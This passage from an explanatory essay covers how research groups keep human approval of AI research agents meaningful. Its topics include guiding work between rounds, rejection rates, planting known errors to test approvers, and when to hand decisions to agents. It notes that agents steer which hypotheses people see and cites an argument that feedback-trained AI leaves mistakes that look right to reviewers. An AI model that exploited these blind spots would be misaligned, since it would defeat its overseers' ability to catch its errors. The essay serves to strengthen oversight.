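The hospital could combine these. The statistician might spend six of their ten hours on three large decisions, three on results that the automated check flags, and one on a random sample of the results it passes. That last hour covers only three results a week, but about 150 a year, which is enough to show whether the check has started to fail. The hospital could also run just one agent, which may be the best choice for a study that could affect how doctors treat patients.

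### Guiding the work instead of approving it

All of these arrangements have a person judge finished work. An opposing view is that people should guide research as it happens. A person who comes in only at the end has to understand weeks of unfamiliar work at once, had no say in which paths the agents left unexplored, and looks like a delay that somebody will eventually remove.

Queen and colleagues built their system around this idea. The agents investigate one hypothesis per round. Between rounds, a scientist can question an auditing agent about the work so far, then choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. In one project, an astronomer guided 16 rounds, during which the system trained 190 versions of a model that estimates the distances to galaxies. If the astronomer had been asked to approve every version, most of those decisions would have been trivial.

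They also ran the system with and without guidance on a different problem, predicting how mutations affect proteins. The guided version's predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects, compared with 0.531 for the unguided version, and were better on 134 of 217 datasets. The gain is small and comes from one run of each version, and another scientist's guidance might have led to a worse result.

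The better argument for guidance is that it can catch mistakes before much work depends on them. If an agent misreads the discharge dates in the first week of an eight-week project, an approver who checks only at the end won't find the mistake until eight weeks of work depend on it. A weekly conversation might reveal it after one. Guidance also makes the final decision easier, because the approver already knows the project. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave no guidance, and they spent part of their 160 days familiarizing themselves with each result from scratch.

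Guidance has drawbacks too. At an hour a week per project, ten projects take ten hours a week, so guidance also limits how many projects a group can run. The agent usually suggests the next hypotheses, so it has the same power over the options as before. And a scientist who has steered a project for two months will want it to succeed, which makes them a poor judge of whether it has.

For open-ended research, guidance is the better use of a person's time. But it can't replace human approval before any irreversible step, and someone other than the guide should have a say in that approval. On the hospital's map, the professor can't send anything out unless the statistician agrees. If the statistician has guided the analysis, a colleague from another department would be a better second approver.

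### How to tell whether approval is real

Rejection rates are the easiest evidence to collect on whether approvers are really reviewing the work. A low rate has to be compared with how often the agent is wrong, because most of a good agent's work should be accepted. If an independent audit finds serious mistakes in 10% of exclusion lists and the statistician has rejected 1%, at least nine out of ten bad lists are getting through. Nobody should set a target for rejections, because an approver could meet it by rejecting work at random. Review time is also useful, since someone who approves 500 results in ten hours has spent an average of 72 seconds on each.

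The approver should also record a reason in a sentence or two of their own words. "Looks fine" suggests that they didn't check the work closely. "Accepted 36 exclusions, refused four because the notes show the patients died" could only come from a person or an agent that had read the notes. If the agent drafts the reasons, the record is no evidence that the approver read the notes.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure whether approvers catch mistakes. Someone outside the decision inserts a known mistake, sees whether the approver catches it, and removes it before anything depends on it. Approvers should know that this happens, but not when. Queen and colleagues tried it on eight people, who each had an hour to review a paper written by the team's system. The four who had only the paper and the code reported 21 problems, of which one matched a planted error. The four who could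 also question an auditing agent reported 33, of which 14 matched. Some of the other findings may have been real mistakes. With four people in each group the numbers are rough, but they suggest that a diligent reviewer without good tools may catch almost no errors.

Planting one error a week gives about 12 in three months, which is enough to tell an approver who catches most of them from one who catches hardly any, but not to rank two colleagues. The catch rate will probably overstate how well approvers catch the AI's own mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes an AI's work look right to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the kind people miss. The group can partly allow for this by planting copies of real mistakes that earlier audits found.

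The last sign of real approval is that the approver can explain the decision without consulting the agent or the file. A colleague can check this in five minutes by asking what the agent proposed to do, what else it could have done, what the best objection was, and what would have changed the approver's mind. A statistician who approved the exclusions properly can answer these questions a few days later, but one who clicked through them can't, even if the written record looks good.

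When the signs are bad, the group can run fewer agents, merge some of the gates or give the approver more time. It can also admit that the agent is making the decision and list it as the approver. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest letting agents judge a kind of result once audits show they do so no worse than people, and returning it to people if a later audit shows otherwise. That suits checks on code, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, but a person should decide whether to warn doctors about a dangerous interaction, because a person has to answer to the patients if the warning is wrong. The professor and the statistician need a free afternoon for that decision, even if 19 of the 20 agents have to wait.
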